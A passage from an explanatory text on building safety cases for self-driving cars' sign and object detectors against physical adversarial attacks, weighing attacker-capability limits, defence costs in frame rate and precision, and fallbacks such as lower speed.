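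The limit should describe what attackers have, such as money, skill, equipment and access, rather than what happens to the car. In 2021, Cao and colleagues showed that a single printed object could attack a car's camera and lidar together. Many researchers had assumed that nobody could attack all of a car's sensors at once, which seemed reasonable when it meant operating a separate device for each sensor in perfect synchrony. A carmaker that had instead assumed an attacker with a 3D printer would at least have had a reason to ask what that person could do to both sensors.

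A safety argument need not cover very sophisticated stickers on a road sign if someone with the same means could do the same harm, just as discreetly, by removing the sign.

The other main objection is that defences can slow the detector and make it less accurate on ordinary images. On the embedded computer that Wu and colleagues used, AdROD-I cut the detector's speed from 66.9 frames a second to 5.4. It also reduced average precision on ordinary images from 56.2% to 54.1%, and training on patched stop signs reduced it to 53.9%. In the hazard-log example, 12 stickers a year cause about 0.034 severe harms, while natural conditions cause 0.365. A defence that prevented all the harm from stickers but raised the natural harm by 10% would slightly increase the total.

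This is a reason to begin with measures that also help when there is no attack. A map check and quick reports work for stolen and overgrown signs, and a lower speed helps with glare. The carmaker can develop more demanding defences in advance and switch them on if the withdrawal signal shows that attacks are more common than it assumed. AdROD-II similarly waits to turn on its defence within a single drive. It runs at about 69 frames a second until a sign disappears and averages about 14 while the defence is active.

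For some attacks, the carmaker may find no limit that it can both defend and design for. Zhu and colleagues built their object from cardboard, foil and a printed pattern, so almost anyone could afford it. They assumed that the attacker fully understands the fusion software, perhaps from buying a car and reverse engineering it. If the carmaker can't show why getting this knowledge would be difficult, it can't make a conditional claim for such objects. It can then lower the speed or narrow the ODD until the harm is tolerable, or rely on the rate assumption alone and say so in the safety case.
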